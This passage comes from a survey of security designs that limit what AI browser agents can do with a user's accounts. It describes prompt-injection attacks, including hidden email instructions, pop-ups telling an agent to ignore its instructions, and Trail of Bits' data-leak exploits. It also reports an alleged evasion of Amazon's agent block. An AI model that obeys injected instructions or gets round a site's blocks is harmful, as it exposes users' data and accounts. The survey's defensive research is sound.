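In ceLLMate's example, a user lets an agent place one Amazon order of up to 50 dollars. The agent could place two 49-dollar orders without exceeding the limit on either, so ceLLMate can also count matching requests. It also needs the order total, which on Amazon appears on the checkout page but not in the request. The extension therefore copies the total from the page and keeps the copy up to date. The copy is wrong if the agent changes a quantity and orders before the page has recalculated. The prototype slows the agent down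 to give the page time to update, but a complete solution needs the site to help, for instance by disabling the order button until the new total appears.

In ceLLMate, a language model selects policies from a published list at the start of a task, using the user's request and no page content, and the user confirms the selection. ceLLMate merges the policies into one for each site, adds a list of outside servers that the site needs for things like images, and attaches the result to the browser session that the agent controls. It checks every HTTP request from that session and blocks requests to unrelated sites by default, so it would block a request from an injected link to the user's bank.

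Binding the policy to the agent's own session also lets the browser distinguish the agent's requests from the shop owner's, even though they share a cookie and the accounting site attributes both to the owner. The limits are also finer than the "origin sets" that Google describes for Chrome's agent, which control the sites it can work with. Meng and colleagues note that origin sets distinguish only between reading a site and both reading and acting on it. An agent that has to type a search into webmail needs permission to both read and act, which would also let it forward messages.

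ceLLMate is weaker at limiting what the agent reads. If the webmail site returns the inbox as one response with previews of twenty messages, ceLLMate can allow or block the whole response, but it cannot hide nineteen of the previews. AC4A can cover them individually, provided that the configuration file identifies each sender.

### Labelling the page by author

AC4A and ceLLMate both depend on someone describing each website in advance. Villa and Tan wanted to protect sites that nobody has described. This creates a circular problem, because software has to read the page around a button to find out what the button does, and an attacker may have written part of that page.

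Prismata avoids this by giving the labelling model very little to read. This language model receives the user's task and a button's path from the root of the DOM tree, and decides whether the task calls for the button. Villa and Tan call this step the action gate. The path to a "Forward" button might run through the page frame, the message pane and a toolbar, all written by the webmail's developers. An instruction hidden in the body of an email is on another branch, so it isn't in the model's input when the model judges "Forward".

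Some controls do sit inside text that outsiders wrote, such as a link in a product review. Prismata handles these with a method named after Biba's 1977 integrity model, whose rules keep less trusted data from affecting more trusted data. It works down the path one layer at a time:

1. The model receives one element and the elements above it, with everything below hidden.
2. It labels the element's author as the site's developer, a user, a hosted party such as a marketplace seller, or an external party such as an advertiser.
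3. Prismata locks that label before it reveals the next layer.
4. If a heading such as "Reviews" or a descriptive name in the page's code signals outside content, everything below gets the same label, and the model never has to read the review itself.

The final permission for an element e is the more restrictive of the two results:

permission(e) = min(gate(e), author(e))

These rules limit how far a wrong label can spread. Injected text can influence an element's label only if the element's path passes through that text, so an instruction in one email cannot unlock a button elsewhere on the page. No element can receive more trust than its parent. An attacker must get past both the action gate and the author label to unlock a control. The rules do not prevent local mistakes. If the model wrongly accepts a container of reviews as the developer's work, the contents may pass as the developer's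 too, leaving only the action gate to stop an attacker. If the model wrongly rejects a container that is the developer's work, everything inside it is disabled, including controls that the task needs.

To find out how often the method could fail, Villa and Tan collected 5,664 pages and found 90,408 paths leading to untrusted content. Only 1,086 of these had something to click or fill in further down, and 94 of the 1,086 (8.7 per cent, or about 0.1 per cent of all paths) had no earlier signal that outside content was coming. Of the 94, 79 were ordinary links, which should not change anything on a well-built site. Language models did most of the annotation, so their errors carry over into the counts. An attacker can also choose where to post, so the 0.1 per cent figure is less reassuring than it looks.

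Ordinary software then applies the labels. A separate model, which receives the task but none of the page, selects the kinds of author whose text the task requires. Prismata removes text by any other kind of author from the version of the page that the agent reads. If the task needs outside text, Prismata makes that text read-only by removing the identifiers that the agent would use to click on it. Prismata rejects any action aimed at a missing identifier and repeats the whole process at every step.

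In the invoice job, the supplier's message would count as outside text that the task needs. The agent could read it but not follow its links, which would block malicious links but also a genuine link to the supplier's billing site. The browser would disable "Forward" and the mail settings as irrelevant to the task, and leave the new invoice form usable.

### What the tests measured

The three evaluations differ so much that their results do not amount to a ranking.

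| | AC4A | ceLLMate | Prismata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Demonstrations on a game site and a flight booking | Scripts pursuing 12 attacker goals on GitLab | Three kinds of pop-up attack in WebArena, a set of realistic test websites, plus smaller tests |
| Attack success | No figure | 0 of 12 | 85.5% without Prismata, 0.7% with it |
| Tasks completed without an attack | No figure | No figure | 29.9% without Prismata, 26.6% with it |
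| Overhead | No figure | 7.25–15% longer page navigation, about 25 MB of memory | About 47% higher model costs |
| Work for the site owner | Resource tree, subtraction rule and selectors, though outsiders can write these for web pages | Agent sitemap and a list of policies, though trusted outsiders can help | None |

In AC4A's flight-booking demonstration, the agent could read the user's calendar for June 2026 after she granted access, while July stayed covered. It could search flights on Expedia but could not book one until she allowed that particular booking, and the card details in her payment wallet stayed hidden until she granted access to them too. The demonstration confirms that the rules work as designed on those pages, but it does not test whether an attacker could get around the boxes that cover parts of the page, for example by using a keyboard shortcut for a covered button.

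Meng and colleagues tested a much stronger attacker. The injections in WASP, an existing benchmark of attacks on web agents, succeeded less than 17 per cent of the time against the models they tried, so almost any defence would have looked effective. They therefore replaced the agent with scripts that directly pursued the attacker's goals, such as stealing access tokens, deleting a project or adding the attacker's SSH key. ceLLMate blocked all 12 scripts without relying on the agent's judgement, though it relied on a language model to choose the right policy beforehand. However, the policy allowed only reading and writing GitLab issues, and every goal required some other action. The researchers left out WASP's attacks on a Reddit-style forum, most of which consist of posting harmful comments, because posting a comment is a legitimate action.

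The delay grew with the size of the sitemap. A sequence of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without ceLLMate, 14.94 seconds with 100 sitemap entries and 16.02 seconds with 300. The model's thinking time would usually hide a delay of this size. It is less clear how many ordinary tasks an agent can finish under ceLLMate. The nearest evidence is that models chose the correct policies in 94 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the type of website. A wrong choice would block part of the task or give the agent too much access.

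Only Prismata's evaluation had an agent attempt the same tasks with and without the defence. The agent faced pop-ups that offered a shortcut, claimed that the task was complete or told it to ignore its instructions, and an attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the pop-up. Under attack, the agent completed 4.5 per cent of tasks without Prismata and 23.0 per cent with it. In a set of 20 tasks, adaptive attacks, which try over several rounds to mislead Prismata's labelling, succeeded in 65 to 100 per cent of cases without Prismata and in none with it.

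Pop-ups are a favourable case, though, because few tasks need advertisements and Prismata can remove them entirely. The invoice job depends on the supplier's email, so Prismata has to leave it in. The researchers also ran WASP's attacks, including one closer to the invoice job, which tried to change the user's account email address. Without the defence, only one of WASP's 21 attacker goals succeeded in one setting and none in the other, so the failure of all 21 with Prismata on is weak evidence that the defence works. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.4-mini, also completed less than a third of the tasks even in the best conditions. The restrictions might block more or fewer tasks for a more capable agent.

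Prismata does not depend on site owners, but it needs extra model calls as a result. In matched runs, the agent's own requests took 1,781 seconds with Prismata and 1,650 without it. The labelling and policy requests took another 2,347 seconds, though many of the labelling requests run at the same time, so a user would wait less than the full total. Model costs across the 20 tasks rose from about $1.11 to $1.62, and would have risen much further if Prismata had not reused labels for recurring page structures.

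### Unlisted elements and wrong labels

In the object-capability model, a program cannot reach anything for which it has no reference. AC4A and ceLLMate only partly enforce this rule, because each can control only what its map describes. AC4A leaves an element visible when no selector matches it. If the accounting site renamed its "Save" button "Record", a selector that looks for "Save" would no longer match, and AC4A would stop covering the button without any warning. Sharma and Grossman wrote a working configuration for Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's involvement, but they consider keeping such files up to date the biggest practical limitation of their design.

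ceLLMate has a similar gap inside the sites it covers. When a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, protection falls back to what it would have been without ceLLMate. Its designers also leave WebSockets for future work. These are lasting two-way connections that many sites use for live updates, and their messages often have a format that only the site understands. If the owner's webmail deleted messages over such a connection, ceLLMate would not check the deletion.

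Prismata doesn't use a map that can go out of date, but its labels depend on clues in the page. In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) objects that a script from an outside company can write text directly into a site's page, where the text counts as the site's own unless some clue reveals its origin. In his test of 1,270 real pages, the browser's standard method attributed 58.7 per cent of third-party elements to the site itself. He did not measure Prismata's error rate, but the figure indicates how much outside content carries no plain mark of its origin. His alternative records which script created or changed each element. Prismata also processes only text, so it does not protect against instructions inside images.

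Prismata checks a captured copy of the page, so the live page may have changed by the time the browser clicks. ceLLMate avoids most of this problem because it interprets the request rather than the page. An attacker who swaps two buttons can change where the agent clicks, but the resulting request still has to satisfy the policy.

### Harm inside an allowed action

A false bank account number in the supplier's email would pass all three checks, because the agent is allowed to save the invoice whatever number the form contains. ceLLMate could catch the substitution if the sitemap exposed the account number and the owner supplied the correct one as a condition. AC4A does not yet support conditions on values, so even a $200 purchase limit would require its developer to define purchases below that amount as a separate resource.

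Effects on the server are even harder to control from the browser. If the accounting site automatically schedules a payment for each new invoice, all three designs could prevent the payment only by blocking the invoice.

In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) address part of this problem by tracking what influenced an action. They criticise ceLLMate for allowing requests without considering whether untrusted text shaped them, which Meng and colleagues acknowledge was outside their aims. In SPIDES, site operators label each page element as trusted or untrusted and list who may read it. Software replaces untrusted or private text with a placeholder such as `[var_2]`, which the agent can copy into a form without reading the text. If the agent needs to read the text, the software marks all the agent's later actions as potentially influenced by it.

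The user must then approve any action that could use her account if untrusted text may have influenced the action. For the invoice job, suppose the mail provider has labelled the supplier's message as untrusted and private. SPIDES would ask the owner before the agent typed anything from that message into the accounting form. She could notice the wrong account number, but only if she compared it with one she already had.

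Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 purpose-built websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They let the attacker dictate the model's output whenever untrusted text reached it. No attack succeeded, and agents using five models completed 67.1 to 86.1 per cent of the ordinary tasks, with an average of 1.84 approval requests per completed task. The experiment assumed that users always recognise an unsafe request, which real users will not do. It also relied on complete labels. SPIDES treats an element on a trusted site as trusted and public if neither it nor anything that contains it has a label, so a forgotten label removes protection, as a missing selector does in AC4A.

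### Changing the limits during a task

Of the three main designs, only AC4A describes a control for withdrawing permission while the agent works. The shop owner could open the dashboard when the form is half filled in and remove the permission to create invoices. AC4A would then recalculate which parts of the page to cover.

ceLLMate fixes the policy once the user has confirmed it. The policy then stays frozen until she explicitly updates it, which prevents a web page from persuading the agent to widen its own access. Meng and colleagues designed the system for tasks that start with a single instruction, and they neither describe nor test a withdrawal halfway through. Adding one looks feasible, because ceLLMate already looks up every request in a table of permissions. Replacing "allow" with "deny" for CreateInvoice would stop the next attempt to save, even if the agent had already clicked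 the button, provided that the browser had not yet sent the request.

Prismata recalculates its labels at every step, but always from the same task. The limits can therefore change when the page changes, but not when the owner changes her mind. Villa and Tan describe no control for withdrawing part of the agent's authority, so she would have to stop the agent or restart it with a narrower task.

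## Can an agent act for a user without holding the user's credentials?

AC4A, ceLLMate and Prismata restrict an agent only while their software sits between the agent and the website. Their limits don't apply to a copy of the shop owner's session cookie that ends up somewhere else, such as in a log or on an attacker's computer. An agent can avoid holding the owner's credential if the website issues it a separate one with fewer rights, or if an intermediary keeps the owner's credential and makes requests on the agent's behalf.

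Cookies, passwords and API keys (long-lived secrets that programs send with their requests) are all strings, and anyone who has the string can use the access it grants. Stopping the agent doesn't disable copies of the string, which work until the website rejects them. An agent that never had the string can't copy it, so the owner can cut off the agent's access by changing a record at the website or the intermediary.

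*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual practice "authorization by exposure". Developers put a reusable secret in the software that runs the agent, so a single successful prompt injection can give an attacker lasting control of the account. The paper cites an audit of 17,022 agent skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code. The audit found exploitable and persistent credential leaks in 520 of them, about 3 per cent.

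### Tokens and scopes

OAuth is the established way for a website to issue a separate credential. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) gives the example of an online calendar that needs to read a traveller's itinerary from an airline.

1. The calendar sends the traveller to the airline's login page, with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. She signs in there, so the calendar never receives her password, and agrees to the list.
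3. The airline's authorisation server issues an access token to the calendar.
4. The calendar sends the token with each request, and the airline checks it before returning any data.

The token keeps working when the traveller is offline, which was one of OAuth's aims. The airline can cancel the token without signing her out. A thief can usually use a stolen access token, like a stolen macaroon, but only for the permissions it carries.

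OAuth calls these permissions scopes. A service's developers define them in advance, and each covers a fixed set of methods, which are the requests programs can make to the service. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) counted 79 methods but 10 scopes in Gmail, and 120 methods but 13 scopes in Dropbox.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that adding more scopes would not solve the problem. A bank can ask a user whether an agent may make transfers, but an ordinary scope cannot express "transfer 100 dollars to Bob". The bank would need an unlimited number of scopes to cover every recipient and amount, and some amounts are unknown until the task is under way, as in "pay a quarter of my Citi balance". RFC 9396, an OAuth extension, lets a permission include exact values, but the user would then have to approve each call separately.

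Their alternative, PAuth, sends the user's task to every service involved. A language model at each service translates the task into the call the service should expect. In the Citi example, the user pays from an account at Chase, so Chase expects a payment to Citi of one quarter of the Citi balance. Citi signs the balance it reports so that the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but asks the user about one of $101.

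On the researchers' own benchmark, PAuth accepted all 100 ordinary tasks and blocked all 634 calls that departed from the task. Those results depend on clearly worded tasks and correct translations. Each service also needs access to a language model, which makes PAuth much harder to adopt than a new scope.

### Identifying the agent

OAuth also assumes that a person is present to give consent and that one program deals directly with one service. According to *AI Identity* (2026), agents break both assumptions, so developers who use OAuth unchanged either let the agent reuse the user's token or give it a broad, permanent API key. The service then has no reliable record of whether the user or the agent acted.

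South and colleagues propose separate records for the user, the agent and the permission. They build on OpenID Connect, an addition to OAuth that lets a provider such as Google confirm who someone is.

- The user's ID token identifies the person, as in an ordinary login.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token connects the two. The user signs it, and it can set out what the agent may do. It also carries an expiry time or an address where a service can check whether she has revoked it.

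With these tokens, the accounting site could recognise the agent as a separate principal. The shop owner could revoke the delegation and stay signed in, or cut off one agent and keep another. She could also write limits for an agent in ordinary language. A model would turn them into formal rules for her to review, and conventional software would enforce the rules.

South and colleagues illustrate the design with use cases but do not measure how well it works. They acknowledge that users may have to sign in again for every service, that the identity provider can track which services an agent visits, and that the service itself must sometimes enforce the limits. The agent also still holds reusable authority. Yu and colleagues compare ten existing approaches with their own and mark authenticated delegation as failing to keep such authority away from a compromised agent.

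### Session keys by trust level

In *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, Kim and Kim (2026) describe a website they built with a login for agents. A separate authorisation server issues each agent a session key, a temporary secret whose lifetime depends on how much the user trusts the agent.

| Trust level | Last moment to use the key | Time allowed after first use |
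|---|---|---|
| High | 1 day after issue | 2 hours |
| Medium | 12 hours after issue | 1 hour |
| Low | 6 hours after issue | 5 minutes |

The login has five steps.

1. The user asks the server for a key at one of these levels. The server creates the key but sends her only its identifier, which she passes to the agent.
2. The agent exchanges the identifier for the key. The server first checks that the agent belongs to the right trust group, and it refuses a repeated request.
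3. The website displays a new random number of 32 digits. The agent computes an HMAC, the keyed code that macaroons also use, from the number and the session key, and submits it with the key's identifier.
4. The website fetches the key from the server and repeats the calculation. If the codes match, the agent is in.
5. The website applies the user's rules on which data that agent may see, and logs the agent out when its time is up.

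Kim and Kim ran five trials for each condition and trust level. Every valid attempt succeeded and every invalid one failed. An agent with low trust could read the user's email address but not her phone number. Agents took 127 to 140 seconds on average to log in and retrieve the permitted data, and refused attempts took 99 seconds. The model's processing probably took up most of this time, since everything ran on one system without network delays.

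These trials confirm that the parts work together, but they do not test an agent misled by a web page. The purchase at the end was simulated, and the agent entered the user's card details itself after reading them from the website. Logging the agent out would not remove those details from its memory. Kim and Kim describe how keys expire but no way to withdraw one early. After login, the website has its own copy of the key, so cancelling the key at the server would not end an open session unless the server also notified the website.

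### Choosing permissions for a plan

An intermediary can keep the real credential away from the agent. Zhou and Zhang call this credential separation and give MiniScope and SUDP as examples.

MiniScope is for agents that call a service's methods directly instead of clicking on its pages. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope identifies the scopes it needs. It prompts the user for any that she has not already granted, and she can allow a scope once, for the session or permanently. The agent receives a session token to attach to its calls. MiniScope checks each call against the permissions for that token, replaces the token with the user's real credential and forwards the call.

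Choosing the scopes takes some calculation because several can permit the same method. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 methods. MiniScope gives each scope v a value xᵥ, which is 1 if it selects the scope and 0 if not, and then solves:

minimise Σ cost(v) · xᵥ

so that, for every call e in the plan, Σ xᵥ ≥ 1 over the scopes that permit e

MiniScope selects the set of scopes that covers the whole plan while permitting the fewest methods in total.

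The set of scopes that permits the fewest methods isn't always the safest. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines cases where two sets are both sufficient and neither contains the other. Suppose one scope lets the agent read and label mail, and another lets it read and delete mail. A plan that only reads mail could use either. Both scopes permit two methods, so MiniScope's count is the same for both, although deleting mail can do far more damage than labeling it.

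Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on artificial requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. It added 1 to 6 per cent to the running time. When they asked language models to choose the scopes instead, proprietary models found the best set in 70 to 83 per cent of cases and open-weight models in 20 to 34 per cent. They also found six ChatGPT and Claude connectors that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 methods when 32 would have been enough, and the extra access included changing and deleting mail.

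In a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, users had to confirm 18 to 60 per cent of the requests, depending on how cautious the user was. If an email contains a hidden instruction to delete it and the user has allowed only reading, MiniScope has to ask her for wider access, which she can refuse. If she has already granted a scope that includes deletion, MiniScope allows the deletion.

The user revokes a permission by editing its entry in MiniScope's store. Each session works from its own copy of the permissions, so revoking one during a task also requires changing that copy.

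### Approving one exact operation

The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) narrows the permission to a single operation. The agent can only propose what to do. A custodian, which can be a program on the user's computer or a hosted service, stores the secret in encrypted form. It can unlock it only with a key that comes from the user's passkey, a sign-in credential kept on her phone or computer.

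1. The agent proposes an operation. Software writes it in a fixed format that includes the action, the account, every value that affects the result, an expiry time and the number of times the custodian may perform it.
2. The custodian creates a random number that works only once, and sends it to the user's device with the proposal.
3. The device displays the operation. If the user approves, her passkey signs a code for that operation and, in the same step, supplies the value from which her device makes the unlocking key.
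4. The device sends the approval and the unlocking key to the custodian over a channel that the agent cannot read.
5. The custodian checks the random number, the expiry time and the signature.
6. It unlocks the secret, performs the operation and returns only the result to the agent.

The code that the passkey signs is

β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

Here o is the operation, r is the random number, and the label is fixed text that marks the code's purpose. H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. If the agent changed the supplier's account number after the user approved the invoice, H(o) would change and the signature would no longer match. Because r works only once, the agent can't reuse an old approval.

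Approving every search of a mailbox would soon become tedious, so SUDP also allows standing grants, which let the custodian repeat an operation until the grant expires. Yu and colleagues suggest these for low-risk actions such as reading an inbox.

They prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who controls the agent can neither obtain the secret nor cause an operation that the user did not approve. The proof also assumes that the fixed format includes everything that matters, the device displays it faithfully, and the custodian performs exactly what it received. An attacker who takes over the custodian while it is using a secret can steal that secret, and the user can still approve something harmful.

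In 100 test runs on one machine, an operation through the custodian took 1.21 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.45 for a direct call. Under a standing grant, each repeat took about 0.52 milliseconds. The approval request added 509 bytes. The added time and data are tiny, but the tests used software in place of the passkey, and nobody measured how long people take to approve operations or how carefully they read them.

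### The invoice job with a cookie, a token and a custodian

Suppose the shop owner withdraws her permission after the agent has read the supplier's invoice but before it has saved anything in the accounts.

If a remote agent has copied a user's cookies, the copies stay valid even if the user stops the agent or deletes the cookies from her own browser. To revoke them, she has to sign out of each website, and this works only if the site cancels the session on its own server.

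With delegated tokens, the agent calls the two services directly, so the half-filled form becomes a request it has not yet sent. The owner removes the agent's access in each service's settings. How soon the tokens stop working depends on how each service checks them.

With a custodian, she might have approved ten minutes of searches for the supplier's messages. The agent now proposes paying one invoice and gives the amount and the supplier's bank account number. She declines and has the custodian delete the search grant. As with SPIDES, the request for approval also gives her a chance to spot a false account number.

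| The agent works with | What it could do before the withdrawal | What the withdrawal removes | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied cookies | Anything the owner can do on either site | Both sessions, including the owner's own access | Copies for any site that did not cancel the session |
| Delegated tokens | Read all her mail and create invoices for any supplier, if the scopes are that broad | Both tokens and every copy of them | The owner's sessions and the access of her other programs |
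| A custodian | Search the supplier's messages and propose invoices | The search grant, since she never approved the invoice | The owner's sessions and the secrets that the custodian holds |

The custodian leaves the owner with the least to revoke, but it concentrates the risk in one place. If she stops trusting the custodian itself, she has to replace its secrets at both websites.

### Websites without an interface for agents

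The main objection is that most websites don't offer the interfaces these designs need. Kim and Kim report from an earlier case study that online shops have no standard way for a customer to authorise an agent to buy things. The shops did not support limits set by the user, automated purchases or logins without a person. Sharma and colleagues assume that the necessary interfaces exist, and Zhu and colleagues leave browser agents to future work. When a site has only pages for people, the agent uses the user's session instead, with all its authority.

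South and colleagues suggest adding an entry to robots.txt, the file in which websites publish instructions for automated visitors. The entry would direct agents to a separate address where they would present their delegation tokens. They also suggest that AI companies act as identity providers, which would spare users some of the setup. Both ideas would help agents find and use an interface, but each site would still have to build one. Kim and Kim have published their code to make this easier.

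SUDP requires less of websites because the custodian uses whatever credential the service already accepts. The agent makes its usual call with a placeholder for the secret, and the service needs no changes. This works well for a service that accepts API keys. For a site that accepts only cookies, a custodian could in principle hold the cookie and attach it to approved requests, but it would need a map of the site's requests, as ceLLMate does.

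The custodian would also have to inspect the pages it sends back to the agent. Yu and colleagues warn that a service's response can itself contain something that gives access, such as a password-reset link. They measured SUDP over a connection within one machine, so its performance on ordinary websites is unknown.

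## Who sets an agent's limits, and who can withdraw them?

Every restriction described so far starts with a decision about what the agent may do. In the invoice job, the shop owner can make that decision herself, or software can turn her request into a policy. The company that runs the accounting site can also refuse all agents, even one its customer has authorised. Any of these decisions can change while the agent is working.

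### Controls for the user

A browser agent can offer its user several controls. Each holds against a manipulated model only if other software enforces it.

| Control | What has to enforce it | When a withdrawal takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Logged-out or separate browser profile | The browser, by keeping the user's cookies out of the agent's profile | When the user signs out in the agent's profile and the site cancels that session |
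| Permission for each site | Software that checks where each action or request is going | At the next check |
| Confirmation before a sensitive action | Software that recognises the action and holds it until the user answers | At once, but only for the action she refuses |
| Stop button | The software that carries out the model's actions | Before the next action, though perhaps too late for one already under way |
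| Removal of access | The browser, by disabling an extension, or the website, by cancelling a token | When the browser unloads the extension, or when the site next checks the token |

A separate browser profile protects the owner's accounts only until she signs the agent in, but it still makes revocation easier. The site normally starts a second session for the agent's profile, so she can sign out there and keep working in her own.

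Google's origin sets for Chrome's agent are a form of per-site permission. They can keep the agent off the owner's bank website but are too coarse to stop it from forwarding her mail.

Asking the user to confirm an action is a reliable safeguard only if the system reliably decides when to ask. In the City-Explorer tests, the wording of the user's instructions affected whether OpenAI's Operator asked before posting. A browser that held back every payment request under a fixed rule would not depend on how the model interpreted those instructions.

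The best place for a stop button depends on where the agent runs. According to Judge Smith's (2026) appeals court opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. A stop button in the local browser could therefore block further actions even if the servers kept sending instructions.

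Having a switch in the settings doesn't prove that it works. According to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*, two Comet users sued Perplexity in November 2026, alleging that the browser kept collecting the addresses of websites they visited after they had switched the collection off. The allegation concerns data collection, not the agent's actions, but an ordinary user would find it just as hard to check whether a permission switch works.

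### Missing isolation in agentic browsers

In January 2026, the security company Trail of Bits reported in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* that it had exploited several browsers with built-in agents. It did not name them, because the makers declined to coordinate the disclosure. The browsers reused the user's cookies for the agent's requests, so a malicious page could direct the agent to another site where the user was signed in.

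Trail of Bits describes four ways for data to cross a boundary it should not cross:

- Text from an untrusted page or file enters the agent's conversation.
- Private data from a signed-in site enters the conversation.
- Data from the conversation changes a website or the browser's history.
- Data from the conversation leaves in a request to the internet.

An attacker who combines the first and last can steal what the user has told the agent. Adding the second exposes the user's accounts as well. In one test, the researchers sent a malicious direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the agent collected contact names or pieces of other messages and sent them out. In another, a malicious page made the agent open a login link for the attacker's account. The user could then have entered private information there, believing the account was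 her own.

A list of permitted sites did not always prevent the leaks. The researchers had an agent open an invented address under a permitted domain, with the stolen data as part of the address. The browser still had to look up the address, and anyone able to watch unencrypted lookups could read the data. The demonstrations used unnamed products, so they do not show how common each fault is or which makers have since fixed it.

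In the short term, Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser that cannot use the user's cookies, history or stored data. The user could sign in again there when a task required it. For the longer term, it proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would record the origin of every page and file that entered the conversation, and would then apply these rules:

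| Origins in the conversation | Requests the agent may make |
|---|---|
| None | Any |
| One | Only to that origin |
| Two or more | None |

The last rule exists because the browser cannot tell which origin influenced the model. The rules would stop an instruction in an email from sending the owner's mail to another site, but they would also prevent the invoice job, because once the agent opened the webmail site, it could make requests only to that site and could not open the accounting form. The owner would have to copy the invoice herself, or the browser would need an exception for this pair of sites, which would again let data pass between them. The rules would also let a malicious page collect anything the user had typed into the conversation, if the agent sent it to the page's own origin.

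### Approval fatigue

The owner could approve that exception when the agent needed it. This works only if she reads what she approves, and people who see many similar requests may stop reading them. Trail of Bits considered showing users the exact text the model receives from each attachment or tool. It warned that users might accept long documents blindly, which would produce "security theater". It did not measure how often this happens.

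The experiments described earlier measured how often software requested permission, but not how carefully people responded. At SPIDES's average of 1.84 requests per completed task, an owner who entered twenty invoices a day would see about 37 requests, almost all of them harmless. Cautious users faced the most confirmations in the MiniScope simulation, so a cautious setting could become less effective as its user gets into the habit of pressing "Allow".

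Zhou and Zhang survey several ways for an agent to request permission less often. Janus applies rules that the user has already set, then passes any remaining calls to a permission assistant, which can consult her. Another approach lets her attach a reusable answer (allow, ask or deny) to a kind of consequence, so that she could permit new draft entries but always require confirmation for payments. Prudentia avoids some requests by guiding the agent towards plans that its policies already permit. Other researchers use the context and the user's earlier preferences to predict what she would choose.

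Of these methods, prediction differs most from consent. A saved rule applies a choice the owner has made, while a prediction can grant access she would have refused. She may also not know that software granted a permission on her behalf, in which case she is unlikely to withdraw it.

### Software that writes the policy

Software can write the whole policy before the agent starts. Conseca derives it from context that someone has designated as trusted. In the invoice job, that context could include the owner's request and her own list of suppliers, but not the supplier's email. The resulting policy could let the agent search for this supplier's messages and create one new invoice in the supplier's name. The email could not have influenced the policy, though an instruction in it could still mislead the agent.

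This protection depends on what counts as trusted. If anyone can add an entry to the supplier list through a form on the shop's website, an attacker can influence the policy by adding one. The context may also lack something the job needs. For example, Conseca could not determine from the supplier list that this month's invoice is on a separate billing site.

Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that serves as evidence from information whose source has the authority to grant permission. The supplier's email can provide the invoice amount, and the owner's address book can confirm which address belongs to the supplier, but neither can authorise a payment, however accurate it is. Task Shield, another system in their survey, checks whether an action contributes to the user's task. Zhou and Zhang treat this as a test of relevance, not a source of authority, because an action can be useful for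 a task without the user having permitted it. Paying the invoice would help settle the supplier's account, but the owner asked only for an entry in her books.

Progent checks an agent's tool calls against the conditions in a policy. A tool call is a request in a fixed format, such as `create_invoice` followed by a supplier and an amount, and the conditions can cover these values. For example, a policy could allow `create_invoice` for the stationery supplier up to 200 pounds and reject the same call for anyone else. A click on a web page has no such format, so a browser would first need a translation like ceLLMate's sitemap.

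When the agent discovers that it needs more access, Progent requires approval before widening the policy. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ adds no authority if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A new policy narrows the old one only if every call it allows was already allowed under the old one. If the new policy allows even one additional call, it widens access, even if it removes a hundred other calls. Revocation only removes permitted calls, so software can apply it immediately, without the approval meant for wider access.

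The approval step is secure only if an attacker cannot give the approval. Zhou and Zhang define an approval as explicit confirmation by a user or designated reviewer. If the agent's own model could confirm its requests, an instruction hidden in an email could lead it to ask for more access and then approve its own request. Progent's checks also miss any effect that a tool's description leaves out, such as an automatic payment.

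#### Policies that are too narrow or too broad

The lowest accuracy in the ceLLMate tests for choosing policies was 94 per cent. If that rate applied to each of the two sites in the invoice job and the errors were independent, the chance of getting both right would be 0.94 × 0.94, or about 88 per cent. The models that Zhu and colleagues tested had more trouble choosing scopes.

A policy that is too narrow interrupts the task, and the owner has to approve more access, find another way to do the job or finish it herself. As a rough indication of the effect, Prismata's restrictions lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by about three percentage points. A policy that is too broad may go unnoticed for months because the agent still finishes its work. Complaints from users will therefore tend to push developers towards broader policies.

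Zhou and Zhang want evaluations to examine what an agent could have done without authorisation as well as what it did. A test that only checked whether ChatGPT's Gmail connector completed its tasks would have missed that the connector had access it didn't need.

A policy may also need to change during the task. DRIFT, which Zhou and Zhang also describe, plans a sequence of function calls with limits on their values and can revise both while the agent works. This helps when the invoice turns out to be on another site. But if the revision relies on a page the agent has just read, whoever wrote that page may influence what the agent is allowed to do next.

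### When the website refuses the agent

Even a precise policy from the user may not settle whether a website has to accept her agent. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity centres on this question.

Amazon's lawyer wrote to Perplexity's chief executive on 31 October 2025. In the letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Kaba (2025) says that Perplexity had placed customers' orders through Amazon accounts it managed itself, and had agreed in November 2024 to stop. In August 2025, Amazon found Comet's agent working in customers' own accounts while identifying itself as Google Chrome. Amazon blocked it, but Kaba alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded the block. The companies still dispute whether Perplexity deliberately changed how the agent identified itself.

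The technical question concerned the user-agent string, a line in a browser's request that identifies the software that sent it. Amazon wanted Comet to use this line to show when its agent was active, which would have made the agent easy to block. Perplexity chose not to do this.

Amazon gave several reasons for wanting control over agents in its store.

- It cannot monitor or restrict harmful behaviour by an agent that it cannot recognise.
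- Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection and phishing, which put customers' data at risk.
- The agent might miss the best price or delivery option, and it did not offer to add products to an existing delivery.
- Amazon had to spend time and money investigating the agent and building defences against it.

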